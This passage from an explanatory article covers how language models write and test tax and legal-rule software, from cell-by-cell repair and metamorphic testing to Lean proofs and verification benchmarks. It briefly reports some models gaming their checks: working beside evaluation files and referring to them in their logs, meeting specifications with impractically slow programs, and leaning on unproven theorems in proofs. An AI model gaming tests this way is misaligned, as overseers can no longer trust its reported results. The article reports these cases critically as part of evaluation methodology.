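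1. A script finds the cells on each form and creates an empty function for each one that needs computing.
2. A language model reads the form and its official instructions, then fills in the functions.
3. The program runs on example returns for which the correct value of every cell is available, and a script compares the results cell by cell.
4. When a cell disagrees, the model receives that cell's instructions and a description of the mismatch, and rewrites only that function. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until everything matches, for up to 20 rounds.

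Comparing every cell makes errors much easier to find. If the function for the state tax deduction is wrong, the taxable income, the tax and the refund can all be wrong too. Checking only the refund would show that the program had a fault but not where, while comparing the cells in order would show that the deduction is the first wrong value.

The example returns came from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program, with at most two for each form. They exercised 44% of the generated program's branches, so the repairs could not fix mistakes in the other 56%, where correctness depends only on how well the model interpreted the instructions.

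After the repairs, the researchers tested the program on returns from TaxCalcBench, a public collection by Michael Bock and colleagues, with answers from certified accountants. They also tried two simpler ways of writing the program. In *one-pass translation*, the model writes it once, without feedback. In *self-debugging*, the model sees what went wrong when the program ran and may revise any part of it. The table gives the percentage of returns for tax year 2025 on which every cell was right.

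| Model | Computes each return | Computes, with web search | Program, one pass | Program, self-debugging | Program, cell-by-cell repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38 | 66 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 (medium setting) | – | – | 17.5 | 37.5 | 95 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40 | 64 | 52.5 | 95 | 85 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40 | 48 | 55 | 92.5 | 72.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | – | 27.5 | 75 | 75 |
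| Kimi K3 | 6 | – | 62.5 | 95 | 85 |
| Qwen 3.6 8B | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every model tested both ways did better by writing and repairing a program than by computing each return itself. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gained the most. It could hardly compute a return without searching the web, but after self-debugging, its program got 95% of returns right. However, Qwen 3.6 8B, a much smaller model, never produced a program that got any return right, so feedback does not make up for a model that is too weak.

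The evidence for cell-by-cell repair, the researchers' new method, is much weaker. GPT-6 got 95% of returns right in one pass and 100% with ordinary self-debugging, so the new method added nothing. Self-debugging beat cell-by-cell repair for both Claude models and Kimi K3, and matched it for Gemini. Only GPT-5.5 gained a great deal from the new method. Han and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have trained its models so heavily on debugging whole programs that they do not need help finding the fault.

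The results for tax year 2024 make the choice of repair method even less clear. GPT-5.5 did far better with self-debugging, at 73% against 35%, the reverse of its 2025 result. GPT-6's one-pass program got every 2024 return right, but only 86% were right after self-debugging. A model that is free to revise a whole program can break parts that already worked, especially when it has only a few examples to check against.

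GPT-5.5's low score with cell-by-cell repair in 2024 came mostly from errors in one cell, the refund line on the main tax form. The program got 91% of all cells right, but every return with a refund was wrong. Correcting one function would have fixed all of those returns.

### How many returns the scores cover

Han and colleagues describe a test on 51 returns, but only the 2024 percentages fit that number. The 2025 scores for models that computed returns themselves are all multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 returns. The 2025 scores for programs are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests 40.

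This matters because the ten missing returns could be difficult ones. GPT-6 with web search got 33 of the 50 right, so if the 40 are part of the 50, it got at most 33 of the 40 right, or 82.5%. Its program got all 40 right, so the program's lead could be as small as 17.5 percentage points instead of 34. On the same assumption, Claude Opus 5.5 with web search got at least 22 of the 40 right, while the program it wrote in one pass got 21. Writing a program therefore didn't improve that model's results until the model also had feedback.

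The test returns were also not completely separate from the repairs. The researchers' repair instructions mention TaxCalcBench by name and state that the reference code often rounds to whole dollars only when it detects a return from that collection. This reveals a rounding convention but none of the answers. However, a real tax program would need to round every return by the same rule.

Contamination is possible here too, because TaxCalcBench has been public since 2025. It probably had little effect, since a model that had memorised the answers should have scored higher than 38% when it computed the returns itself.

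These doubts leave the main comparison standing for GPT-6, although a perfect score on 40 or 51 returns says little about unusual taxpayers.

### Why forms are easier to translate than statutes

Section 121 shows how much work a form can save a translator. Its later paragraphs change figures and conditions in earlier ones, so nobody can apply the first paragraph without reading the rest. For some couples, the limit is the sum of what each spouse's limit would be if they had never married. For a surviving spouse, the reader must check whether the couple would have qualified immediately before the death. Without a form, the translator has to find these dependencies and work out the order of the calculation.

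On a tax form, the IRS has already done most of the work of turning the law into a calculation. The lines follow the order of calculation, and the instructions for each line usually refer only to earlier lines or attached worksheets. The IRS writes the instructions for ordinary taxpayers and puts each year's changes into a new edition, whereas changes to a statute may be spread across several acts. Forms also make code easier to test, because a completed return shows the value on every line, including intermediate values that a statute doesn't provide.

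However, forms have less legal authority than statutes, and a program based on them follows the IRS's reading of the law. If a court rejected that reading, the programmers would have to find every cell that depended on it, and the form might not show which section of the statute was involved. Catala makes the affected code easier to find because it places code beside the legal text.

The method also depends on having a suitable form. The IRS must publish the whole calculation because American taxpayers work out their own tax, whereas in France the tax administration does the calculation. Merigoux and colleagues found that lawyers at French agencies write a detailed description of the rules in ordinary language, and programmers work from that, often without reading the statute. Catala's designers interviewed staff at one large agency and learned that these descriptions were often incomplete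 or ambiguous, and that programmers spent hours on the phone asking the lawyers what they meant. A language model could start from the same descriptions, but it might guess at the meaning instead of asking.

### The income shortcut in the generated code

Even official forms leave gaps that a model can fill incorrectly. For instance, the generated function for the cap on the state tax deduction uses adjusted gross income (AGI) instead of modified adjusted gross income (MAGI). The comment above it reads "MAGI (~AGI)", so the model generated the correct term but treated the two as roughly equal.

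Another part of the published code handles the difference correctly. Schedule 1-A, a newer form that includes deductions for tips and overtime, also depends on modified income. GPT-6's code for that form takes adjusted gross income, adds four kinds of excluded income from Puerto Rico, other US territories and abroad, and uses the total throughout. The state tax cap should count the same kinds of income, but nothing in the published code passes that total to the cap's function. Han and colleagues plan to release the full program, which would show whether another part of it makes the correction.

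The model may have gotten Schedule 1-A right and the state tax cap wrong because the forms lay out the calculations differently. Schedule 1-A has a separate line for each addition and another for the total, so the model had to write a function for each line. The state tax cap is a single line on its form, and its steps are in a worksheet in the instructions. The model wrote one function for the whole worksheet and skipped a step.

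Cell-by-cell repair is weakest in the same place. It can check the final deduction against the correct answer, but it has no separate value for checking modified income. If none of the example returns has excluded income that changes the deduction, every cell will match and the loop will finish with the shortcut still in the code.

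## Testing legal software when the right answer is uncertain

The code that Han and colleagues print for the state tax cap uses the wrong definition of income. A test return for someone with a large excluded income could expose the mistake, but the tester would normally need to know that person's correct cap. Software engineers call a source of correct answers a *test oracle*, and they call the difficulty of finding one the *oracle problem*.

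For many taxpayers, there is no authoritative answer to test the software against. *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models* (2025) describes working out the right result for one person as slow, expensive and error-prone. An accountant can do it, but her answer depends on her interpretation of the law, and a court might disagree. Privacy law also prevents most testers from using real returns, so they have to create fictional ones.

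Governments are better able than most to determine the right answer, because they employ people who can decide what the law means. *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) reports that some public administrations have whole departments that invent cases, work out the results from the law and compare them with the software's output. The work is slow, staff have to repeat it whenever the law changes, and they can overlook unusual cases.

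A few well-chosen cases can still reveal serious faults. *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues, 2022) describes a study by Nina Olson, then the IRS's National Taxpayer Advocate, who tested several free filing programs for tax year 2005 with four fictitious taxpayers. Some qualified for special relief after Hurricane Katrina. Several programs had no question about it, so a real hurricane victim would have lost the benefit without seeing any error.

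### Comparing one program with another

If no answer key exists, a tester can run the same tax return through two programs written by different people, a method called *differential testing*. If the results differ, at least one program is wrong, or the two are computing different things. The tester can run thousands of returns this way and study only the ones where the results differ.

For US income tax, the usual second program is TAXSIM, a calculator that the National Bureau of Economic Research maintains for economists, or OpenTaxSolver, the free program that Han and colleagues used for their repairs. Both have faults of their own. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, compared rules written by language models with TAXSIM and traced three kinds of disagreement back to TAXSIM:

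- It reports the alternative minimum tax, a second calculation that some high earners must do, on a separate line from the rest of the income tax. A tester who reads only the main line will think the two programs disagree.
- For years before 2018, it reduces the personal exemption smoothly as income rises, while the statute reduces it in steps of $2,500. This changed the tax by between $2 and $52.
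- For 2023, the version Bae used mixed that year's figures with those for 2022. It charged a single 66-year-old with $593,000 of income about $2,644 too much.

Differential testing can't detect a mistake that both programs share. If two programmers each use adjusted gross income where they should use modified adjusted gross income, their programs will agree on every return, including those where both give the wrong cap. Such mistakes are likely when the programmers worked from the same unclear instructions or when one copied from the other.

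### Checking how two answers relate

*Metamorphic testing* does not require knowing the correct answer. The tester runs a program on two related inputs and checks a relation that must hold between the outputs. We may not know what a 64-year-old owes in tax, but if she were 65 and nothing else changed, she should not owe more, because US law gives older people a larger deduction.

Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues wrote 16 such relations with legal and tax experts, using IRS publications on disability, credits and deductions. Their tool, TenForty, creates a random taxpayer, changes the details specified in the relation, and runs OpenTaxSolver on both versions. If the outputs break the relation, the tool looks for similar taxpayers whose outputs break it by more. It then uses a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions, to describe which taxpayers are affected. In 15 minutes, the tool could test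 more than 36,000 pairs on one relation.

One relation concerned the earned income tax credit, which supports people with low and moderate earnings. In 2020, a couple filing jointly with an income above $56,844 could not claim it, so entering an amount for the credit should not have changed their result. In the 2020 version of OpenTaxSolver, entering an amount changed the result in every pair tested, because the program did not check the income limit properly. The 2018 and 2019 versions had passed the same kind of test.

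The cap on the state tax deduction shows how a test can miss an error if the relation is poorly chosen. An obvious relation is that more income never raises the cap. The generated code passes this test despite using the wrong income, because it lowers the cap or leaves it unchanged when adjusted gross income rises and ignores any increase in excluded foreign earnings.

Suppose a single person has a modified income of $600,000, made up of $480,000 of adjusted gross income and $120,000 of excluded foreign earnings. The correct cap is $10,000, but the generated code gives $40,000. A tester can find this mistake without working out the cap by using a different relation: two people with the same modified income must have the same cap, however much of that income is excluded. The tester compares this person with another single person who has $600,000 of adjusted gross income and no excluded income.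 The code gives them caps of $40,000 and $10,000, which breaks the relation. But the tester has to know that the law uses modified income to write this relation, so a tester who made the same mistake as the model would not think of it.

A relation can also seem fair but be wrong. Suppose a tester assumes that spouses with equal incomes should have the same total cap whether they file together or separately. Two spouses with $300,000 each have a joint cap of $10,000. If they file separately, the official worksheet gives each of them $12,500, or $25,000 in total. The generated code, because of its halving error, gives each spouse $5,000, or $10,000 in total. The faulty code would therefore pass the tester's check, and a correct program would fail it. Whoever writes the relations has to check them against the law as carefully as the code.

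### Language models that write the tests

Writing relations by hand is tedious, and simple ones miss many errors. A program that taxed all income at 12% would satisfy the relation that people with more income never owe less tax, but it would charge $2,400 on taxable income of $20,000. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the correct tax on that income is $2,168, because the first $11,600 is taxed at only 10%.

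Their system, Synedrion, has language models write tax software and test it with *higher-order relations*, which compare rates of change across three or more inputs. It divides the work among several *agents*, each of which is a language model with its own instructions:

1. A tax expert agent reads the official text and turns it into structured data, such as a list of tax brackets, and a description of each function the program needs.
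2. A coder agent writes the functions in Python. A senior coder agent compares them with the descriptions and, if it finds a problem, sends them to a second coder agent with comments.
3. A metamorphic agent invents groups of related taxpayers, runs the program on them and reports any result that breaks a relation. The senior coder agent then repairs the functions responsible.

The metamorphic agent looks for three patterns. The tax should change at a constant rate within some ranges, the rate should jump when an amount crosses certain thresholds, and the tax should stop changing in other ranges. A tax credit for education has all three patterns. It covers all of the first $2,000 of expenses, a quarter of the next $2,000, and nothing beyond that.

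In 2021 the tax rate for a single person rose from 12% to 22% at $40,525. To test for this jump, the agent might choose single people with taxable incomes of $35,000, $40,525 and $48,000. Each extra dollar should add 12 cents of tax between the first two incomes, and about 18 cents on average between the first and the third. A program that applied a flat tax would add the same amount per dollar over both ranges and fail. But the test only requires the second rate to be higher than the first, so a program that used 20% instead of 22% would pass.

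The relations themselves can contain errors. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues print a formula that they say rejects flat taxes. However, it only requires two rates of change within the 12% bracket to differ by less than 0.12. Under a flat tax the two rates are equal, so the formula accepts it. The test with three incomes does not have this fault.

The researchers tried Synedrion on six tasks, from basic tax brackets to retirement payments. They had each model write the program for each task ten times and measured the percentage of test cases each attempt passed. The table gives each model's worst score on the retirement task, which was the hardest.

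| Model | Model alone, reasoning in steps | Agents, no metamorphic tests | Agents, pairwise relations | Agents, higher-order relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 45 | 55 | 69 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 72 | 83 | 88 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 | 78 | 86 | 93 |

The largest gain came before any metamorphic testing, when the tax expert and the senior coder joined the coders. Higher-order relations then added between 15 and 24 percentage points to the worst result. They also increased the amount of text the models processed on the retirement task, from about 111,000 tokens, or pieces of text, without metamorphic tests to 450,000 with higher-order ones. Some of the gain may therefore have come from extra rounds of repair, regardless of which tests prompted them.

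These models date from 2024, and newer ones start from a much higher level. In Han and colleagues' experiment, GPT-6 wrote a nearly perfect program in one pass. The 2024 models' scores also depend on a reference program that the study's researchers wrote by hand for tax year 2021. They checked it at the boundaries between rules and compared parts of it with other software, but they acknowledge that it may contain mistakes. If it does, the scoring would count the same mistakes in a generated program as correct.

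### Generating a case for every branch

Tests using randomly generated taxpayers may never trigger a rule that applies to very few people. CUTECat, a tool that Goutagny and colleagues built for the legal programming language Catala, looks for inputs that together cover every possible path through the program. Their simplified example is a 20% tax, with a rate of 10% for people who earn $10,000 or less and 15% for families with three or more children.

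CUTECat starts with an income of $0 and no children. As the program runs, CUTECat records the conditions that determine the program's route, namely that the income is low and there are fewer than three children. It then reverses the last condition and uses a *solver*, a program that finds values satisfying a list of conditions, to find a matching household. The solver returns an income of $0 and three children. Both lower rates now apply, which triggers Catala's error for conflicting exceptions. Two more households, each with an income of $10,000.01, cover the remaining routes.

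The error here is in the invented law, and the programmer has no authority to choose between the two rates. CUTECat gives a lawyer a specific family to consider, which is easier for her than searching the text for contradictions. The tool can also find divisions by zero and cases for which the law gives no result, all without a list of correct answers.

CUTECat generated 186,390 tests in under seven hours of processor time for the Catala program for French housing benefits, which has 19,655 lines including the text of the law. Because CUTECat treats rounding precisely, it also exposed small differences between Catala's interpreter and the Python code that Catala's compiler produces. The researchers fixed the compiler, where an error could have changed payments even if the Catala program was correct.

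CUTECat gives no warning if a program runs normally but applies the law incorrectly. A lawyer has to check the results, which would take about 3,100 hours at one minute for each of the 186,390 tests. CUTECat also only partly supports lists and dates. It can run programs that use them, but may miss some paths through the code. This is a serious gap for benefits law, where the amount of a benefit often depends on when a decree took effect.

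A similar tool for the generated cap function would produce a test case for a married person filing separately whose cap was above the minimum but below $20,000. At an income of $275,000, for example, the code gives a cap of $12,500, while the worksheet gives $16,250. Anyone who worked through the worksheet would find the halving error. But the tool would never produce a case with excluded foreign earnings, because the function has no input for them. It can test every branch in the code and still miss branches that the programmer left out.

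### What passing tests can establish

Suppose that a tester draws returns at random from all those the program will process, knows the right answer to each, and finds no errors. If the program gets a proportion *p* of all returns wrong, the chance that *n* random returns are all right is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect result, statisticians usually set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

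*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the software makes no errors on 51 randomly chosen returns, we can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is no higher than 5.7%. A tax office with ten million returns could still get up to 570,000 of them wrong. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 random returns without an error. An accountant who took half an hour to work out each correct answer would need about 75 years.

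Even this calculation is too generous to the program by Han and colleagues. Accountants wrote the 51 test returns to cover a range of situations rather than drawing them at random from real taxpayers. The returns might be harder or easier than average, and they might leave out some groups of taxpayers. We can't convert a perfect score into an upper limit on the error rate without knowing the chance of selecting each kind of taxpayer. Even if the selection had been random, the limit would be 7.2% for the 40 returns that the 2025 scores seem to cover.

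Chosen tax returns are often better than random ones for finding faults. A tester who suspects a fault in the code for separate filers can choose a separate filer with an income of $300,000, whereas a random sample might not include one. A tax office therefore needs to test both chosen and random returns. It should also sample small groups separately, because a low overall error rate can hide a group for whom the program is always wrong. If such a group makes up one taxpayer in 10,000, a random sample of 51 has about a 0.5% chance of including a member.

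Testers can run hundreds of thousands of metamorphic tests because they don't need to know the correct answers, but passing these tests is evidence only about how often the program breaks the chosen relation. TenForty stops after 90 successful variations on the same taxpayer, which it treats as very strong evidence that at least 95% of similar variations would pass. Those passes provide little evidence about other taxpayers and none about mistakes that satisfy the relation.

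### Grading a rule against company reports

A tester can sometimes check a program's results against records that other people made for their own purposes. Bae tested a rule of Korean law that decides whether a company is a small or medium enterprise. The status brings tax, public contracting and financing benefits, and listed companies have to state in their annual reports whether they have it. Bae collected 10,901 of these statements by 1,677 companies for the financial years 2015 to 2023, along with every version of the law. He wrote the rule as a program and compared its results with the statements.

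In 2015, Korea replaced limits on employees and capital with an industry-specific limit on average revenue over three years. A company that outgrows the limit normally keeps its status for a three-year grace period. The decree's addendum, closing provisions printed after the main text, also let companies that had qualified under the old test keep their status until 31 March 2018.

Without the addendum, Bae's program agreed with the companies' statements in 83–86% of cases each year from 2015 to 2017. With it, agreement rose to 89–90%. Over all nine years, agreement rose only from 87.8% to 88.9%, because the addendum protected companies for a limited time. A rule limiting each company to one grace period brought the final figure to 89.1%. By comparison, applying the higher revenue limits that Korea introduced in 2025 to all the earlier years changed only 3.5% of decisions about size, so copying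 the revenue limits correctly mattered less than including the addendum.

The statements also gave Bae evidence on a disputed sentence in the addendum. The sentence says that companies protected under the old test "shall not be deemed" small or medium enterprises under the grace period. This could mean that a company cannot have both protections at once, so its three-year grace period begins after March 2018. Or it could mean that the company never gets a grace period. Bae had used the second reading in his program. The two readings gave different results in 189 cases, and the companies' statements supported Bae's reading in 130 of them.

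This evidence is useful, but it can't settle what the law means. No court or ministry appears to have decided the question, and the companies may have misread the sentence too. The result was also sensitive to data errors. Before an audit corrected the way Bae's software read the reports, the split was almost even, at 113 to 104. Bae then checked all 189 by hand. He could decide 170 of them, and his reading led by 111 to 59. A second person who did not know Bae's answers counted 110 to 60. Companies that followed the other reading mostly repeated the previous year's sentence word for word, so many may not have considered the question.

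Bae, who has no legal training, also chose the start date of the ordinary grace period after seeing which date fitted the statements better. The choice held up when he made it using half the companies and tested it on the other half. A practising lawyer agreed with the chosen date and with Bae's reading of the addendum.

The program still disagreed with 1,183 statements. The most common reason seemed to be that Bae had left out the rules on companies owned by or linked to larger groups, which accounted for about 32% of a sample. Another 27% were consistent with companies having used their grace period before his data began. Some of the other disagreements may be mistakes by the companies, so the program's error rate could be higher or lower than 11%.

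### When the grader and the program share a reading

If a grader misreads a provision and writes the answer key accordingly, a program that applies the same misreading gets full marks, while one that applies the provision correctly loses marks. The score then measures agreement with the grader, and it overstates how well the program with the grader's error follows the law.

Bae measured this effect by having four language models write the Korean rule and grading the results against both his own program and the companies' statements. When Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote rules from the provisions his system selected, they matched his program in 98.9% of cases but the statements in only 89.0%. Part of this gap comes from errors in the statements and from ownership rules that nobody modelled.

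The effect is clearer in a comparison of two versions of the same method. Bae compared his selection of provisions with a fixed list of the three main ones. His selection led by 2.1 percentage points when graded against his own program and by 0.6 points when graded against the statements.

Some shrinkage is inevitable because Bae's program agrees with the statements in only 89.1% of cases. If a model's rule moves closer to his program in random cases, about 89.1% of the changes will improve its score against the statements and 10.9% will reduce it. The net gain is 78% of the original, so a lead of 2.1 points should shrink to about 1.6. The lead shrank much further, which suggests that the extra provisions partly helped the model reproduce Bae's reading where the companies disagreed with it. He chose this calculation after seeing the Gemini results, so it needs a new test. In the comparison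 he had planned, no selection of provisions was better across all four models.

Giving a model the right law can still improve the rules it writes. For companies that the addendum protected, the rules Claude Opus 5.5 wrote for 2015 agreed with the statements 93.5% of the time when the model received the addendum and 34.8% of the time when it received the fixed list.

Bae also had to discard his first round of results because the models had worked in a folder that contained the evaluation files, and some of their logs contained references to those files. In a related set of questions, a model given no legal text had produced the correct revenue limit every time. When Bae moved it to an isolated folder, it produced the correct limit only 60% of the time.

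Even with an independent grader, a program and its test can contain the same mistake. The accountants who wrote the returns for Han and colleagues' test had no part in writing the program, but a mistake in an IRS form could cause the same error in both the returns and the program.

Official decisions are also difficult to use as an answer key because they can depend on judgments a program can't make, as Bae's German comparison shows. German hospitals generally have to perform a minimum number of certain operations to keep permission to carry them out. A program that applied the minimum and its written exceptions matched health insurers' decisions in 86% of 7,845 cases. Answering "permitted" every time would have matched 92%, because refusals are rare, but would have missed every refusal, whereas the program identified 86% of them. For 2022 to 2024, insurers permitted about two-thirds of the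 hospitals that were below the minimum and had no written exception. Insurers could refuse only if they had "justified substantial doubts" about a hospital's forecast, and Bae's program had no way to decide whether they did.

### Using the wrong year's law

A tax program that is correct for one year can be wrong for the next. *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models* describes how metamorphic tests exposed an open-source project's failure to update its code for new legislation. The tests need updating too. Married people filing separately could not claim the earned income tax credit in 2020, but the rule changed for 2021, so a test based on the 2020 rule would have reported a false error for 2021.

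Bae used TAXSIM to compute the tax on 2,000 invented US returns for 2013 to 2022, first under the right year's law and then under another year's. The tax differed for most returns, though sometimes only by a small amount, because the IRS adjusts many figures for inflation every year.

| Law applied to the return | Returns on which the tax changed by at least 1% | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Previous year's | 50% | $151 |
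| 2017 | 75% | $540 |
| 2018, after a major tax reform | 87% | $812 |
| 2022 | 91% | $1,062 |

The latest document can be the wrong one, because the IRS usually publishes the adjusted amounts in the autumn before the year they apply to. Somebody who files a 2016 return in April 2017 and looks for the most recent amounts will find those for 2017. Bae tried choosing the latest document for 11 tax years, and it was wrong every time. Checking which tax year each document covered and whether a later one had replaced it gave the right document for all 11.

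Gemini did not need the documents for these years. The programs it wrote without them matched TAXSIM to within a dollar on 97.0% of returns, compared with 97.3% when it had the right documents. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, had memorized fewer of the amounts and did much better with the documents. Without the documents, any model will have the same difficulty with amounts that the IRS publishes after the model's training ends.

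A tax office can look for missed updates by running its 2025 and 2026 programs on the same taxpayer data. Someone with an income of $400,000 who pays $45,000 in state tax can deduct $40,000 for 2025 and $40,400 for 2026. If both programs give $40,000, the 2026 program still has the 2025 cap.

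## Proving that code matches its specification

A tester who runs a tax program on 300,000 returns sees how it handles those returns and can estimate how often it is wrong on others. A proof covers every possible return, but only for the property someone chose to prove.

### How a proof about a program works

A theorem about a program usually has a *precondition*, which limits the inputs, and a *postcondition*, which the output must satisfy. Proving the theorem means showing that every input that meets the precondition leads to an output that meets the postcondition. A *proof checker* accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, regardless of who wrote the proof.

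Here is a theorem about the cap on the state tax deduction. It is written in Lean, the language Han and colleagues used for their tax program. The base is the starting amount, $40,000 for most people in 2025, and the floor is $10,000. The reduction is the amount subtracted for high income.

```
theorem cap_in_range (base floor reduction : Int)
    (h1 : floor ≤ base) (h2 : 0 ≤ reduction) :
    floor ≤ max floor (base - reduction) ∧
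    max floor (base - reduction) ≤ base := by
  constructor <;> omega
```

The second line states two preconditions, that the floor is no higher than the base and that the reduction is not negative. The next two lines state the postcondition, that the cap is at least the floor and at most the base. The last line is the proof. It splits the postcondition into two halves and gives each to "omega", a Lean procedure that proves facts about whole numbers. Omega produces the detailed steps, and Lean's checker, the *kernel*, examines them.

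A person could prove the theorem by considering two cases:

1. If the base minus the reduction is below the floor, "max" picks the floor. The floor is no higher than the base, by the first precondition.
2. Otherwise "max" picks the base minus the reduction. This is at least the floor, or we would be in the first case, and it is no higher than the base, because the reduction is not negative.

Both preconditions are necessary. If a programmer typed $100,000 for the floor by mistake, the cap would be $100,000, and the theorem would not apply.

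### A true theorem about a faulty program

This theorem is true of the code that Han and colleagues print, even though the code uses the wrong definition of income. For the single person with $100,000 of excluded foreign earnings, the code gives a cap of $40,000 instead of $16,000, but both amounts lie between the floor and the base. Income does not appear in the theorem, so no mistake about income can make it false. The theorem also holds despite the halving error for separate filers, because the code keeps their cap between the correct limits of $5,000 and $20,000.

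A stronger postcondition would expose the income error, such as one requiring the cap to equal the official formula applied to adjusted gross income plus the excluded amounts. The proof would fail because the generated function never receives the excluded amounts, and the person above would be a counterexample. But the postcondition only helps if its author knows which income the law uses.

Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that proof has an advantage over testing when people share a wrong assumption. He says that proving forces people to state every assumption, and that the wrong ones turn up as steps nobody can prove. That happens when the code and the specification disagree. If both wrongly use adjusted gross income, for example, the proof succeeds and the error remains. A tax lawyer could still find the error more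 easily in a short specification than in 10,000 lines of code.

### Code in Lean still needs its own proofs

People can write a program in Lean without proving anything about it. Lean's compiler rejects some mistakes in any program, such as using a name where a number belongs, but these checks don't show whether the program calculates tax correctly. Han and colleagues proved that 43 sampled entries matched a reference version, but the 26 forms have 826 computed entries, so most of the program has only been tested.

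Fractions are another difficulty because computers usually store them as *floating-point numbers*, which are binary and accurate to about 16 decimal digits. The number 0.3 has no exact binary form, and in standard floating-point arithmetic three times 0.3 comes out as 0.8999999999999999. An error this small affects a tax bill only if it moves a figure across a rounding boundary or an eligibility limit. But a theorem about exact numbers, like the one above, may not hold for a program that uses floating-point numbers.

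Such differences have defeated differential privacy, which adds random noise to published statistics so that nobody can work out facts about one person. The Lean project cites Mironov's attack, which did this by exploiting floating-point arithmetic.

Lean's logic has traditionally not defined how arithmetic on its built-in floating-point numbers works, leaving it to the processor. Lean can still prove that two functions agree if they do the same operations in the same order, but it cannot prove that a cap stays between $10,000 and $40,000 unless somebody adds assumptions about how the processor rounds. If the generated tax program stores dollars as floating-point numbers, the simplest remedy is to convert the amounts to whole cents. The cap calculation would then be exact, because 30% of a whole number of dollars is a whole number of cents.

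### From person-years to dollars

Proofs about programs used to be extremely expensive. Gerwin Klein and colleagues published the best-known one in 2009, for seL4, the core of an operating system. Verifying its 8,700 lines of C took about 20 person-years, or roughly two lines per person per working day. Few governments would pay that much for a tax program they have to change every year.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of this work language models could do. *Vericoding* means giving a model a formal specification and having it write both the program and the proof. In one task, the model writes a function that adds two binary numbers, and the specification requires the output's value to equal the sum of the inputs' values. The models had five attempts on most tasks and saw the checker's error messages after each failure.

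The researchers collected 12,504 specifications: 7,141 in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus (a tool for the programming language Rust). They discarded those that failed to compile or had other defects, and separately scored 4,006 Lean tasks with weaker specifications. The table shows the results for the rest.

| Language | Tasks | Solved by the best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
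|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

Dafny and Verus pass much of the reasoning to an automatic solver, while in Lean the models had to write more of the proof themselves. Verus is harder than Dafny partly because its programs use integers of limited size, so a proof has to show that no sum becomes too large to store.

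Many of the specifications were translated from another programming language. Bursuc and colleagues had a language model compare each translation with its source, and they read a random sample themselves. They also inspected five successful solutions for each language and source of tasks. In about a quarter of these solutions, the proof was valid but was for a different problem from the one intended, because the specification was too weak (about 9%) or poorly translated (another 15%).

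Models improved quickly on these tasks. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reran 423 of the Lean tasks with newer models. The nine models from 2025 had together solved about 31% of these 423 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% under the original procedure. When it could also reason before answering, see its earlier attempts and search Lean's library of existing theorems, it solved 60.3% within ten calls to the model and 95.0% within 50. The first ten calls cost about $65 for all 423 tasks.

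Most of the gain therefore came from letting the model work as a programmer would. The gain also depended on using a strong model, since the smaller GPT-5.4-mini reached only 57.0% after 50 calls.

The tasks were mostly single functions, and Bursuc and colleagues say a solution typically takes fewer than 100 lines. Some solutions would also be too slow to be useful in practice, because Verina, which supplied 189 of the 423 tasks, sets no limit on running time. *P³* (2026) notes that agents sometimes satisfy such specifications with programs whose running time grows exponentially with the size of the input. A benefits program like that could be proved correct and still not finish before the payment was due.

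### Proofs about whole projects

A tax program has hundreds of functions that depend on one another. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 43 projects with such dependencies, which together had 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. One specification for a bank ledger requires every new account to have a balance of zero. Models had 90 minutes for each project, and a project counted as solved only if they proved every specification, because the code might violate any that remained unproved.

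GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, solved 27 of the 43 projects. It proved 87.3% of the individual specifications, but nine of the 16 unfinished projects had more than ten specifications left to prove. Ye and colleagues found that the remaining specifications in a project often depended on the same few facts about the whole program, which the model had failed to discover. Ten projects were not solved by any of the four model configurations tested.

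Models could sometimes make the proofs easier by changing the program. In five cases, a model replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, slower one and proved that it met all the same specifications. A tax office could often accept the slower program, since taxpayers are no worse off if a return takes a second to compute instead of a millisecond.

Ye and colleagues also gave the models finished code, so they only had to write the proofs. This did not consistently help. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting solved 25 projects, two fewer than when it wrote the code itself, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 10 instead of 8. *VeriSoftBench* (2026), a set of 500 proof tasks from real Lean projects, also supplies the code. Lwin (2026) ran several models on 100 of these tasks in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*. Claude Opus 5 solved all 100 with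 an ordinary coding tool, for a total of $135.

Only 89 of the 100 solutions passed Lwin's stricter check, which rejects proofs that depend on unproven theorems or on anything else beyond Lean's three standard logical assumptions. Lean lets people mark a missing proof with the word "sorry" and carry on, so a new proof can depend on an older theorem that nobody has finished proving. With Lwin's own system, which adds a second model as a reviewer, the score on this check rose to 96. Lwin works for the company Astrio Labs, and the comparison tests his own product.

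Models can also shorten much larger projects when they work with an expert. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, worked with Claude to verify the part of the Move programming language that controls how programs share data. The work produced 39,000 lines of Lean in 27 working days, and the Lean project estimates that it would have taken five to six months without AI. Claude handled routine parts and repaired broken proofs, but Sergey still had to come up with new proof strategies.

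### Converting zlib to Lean

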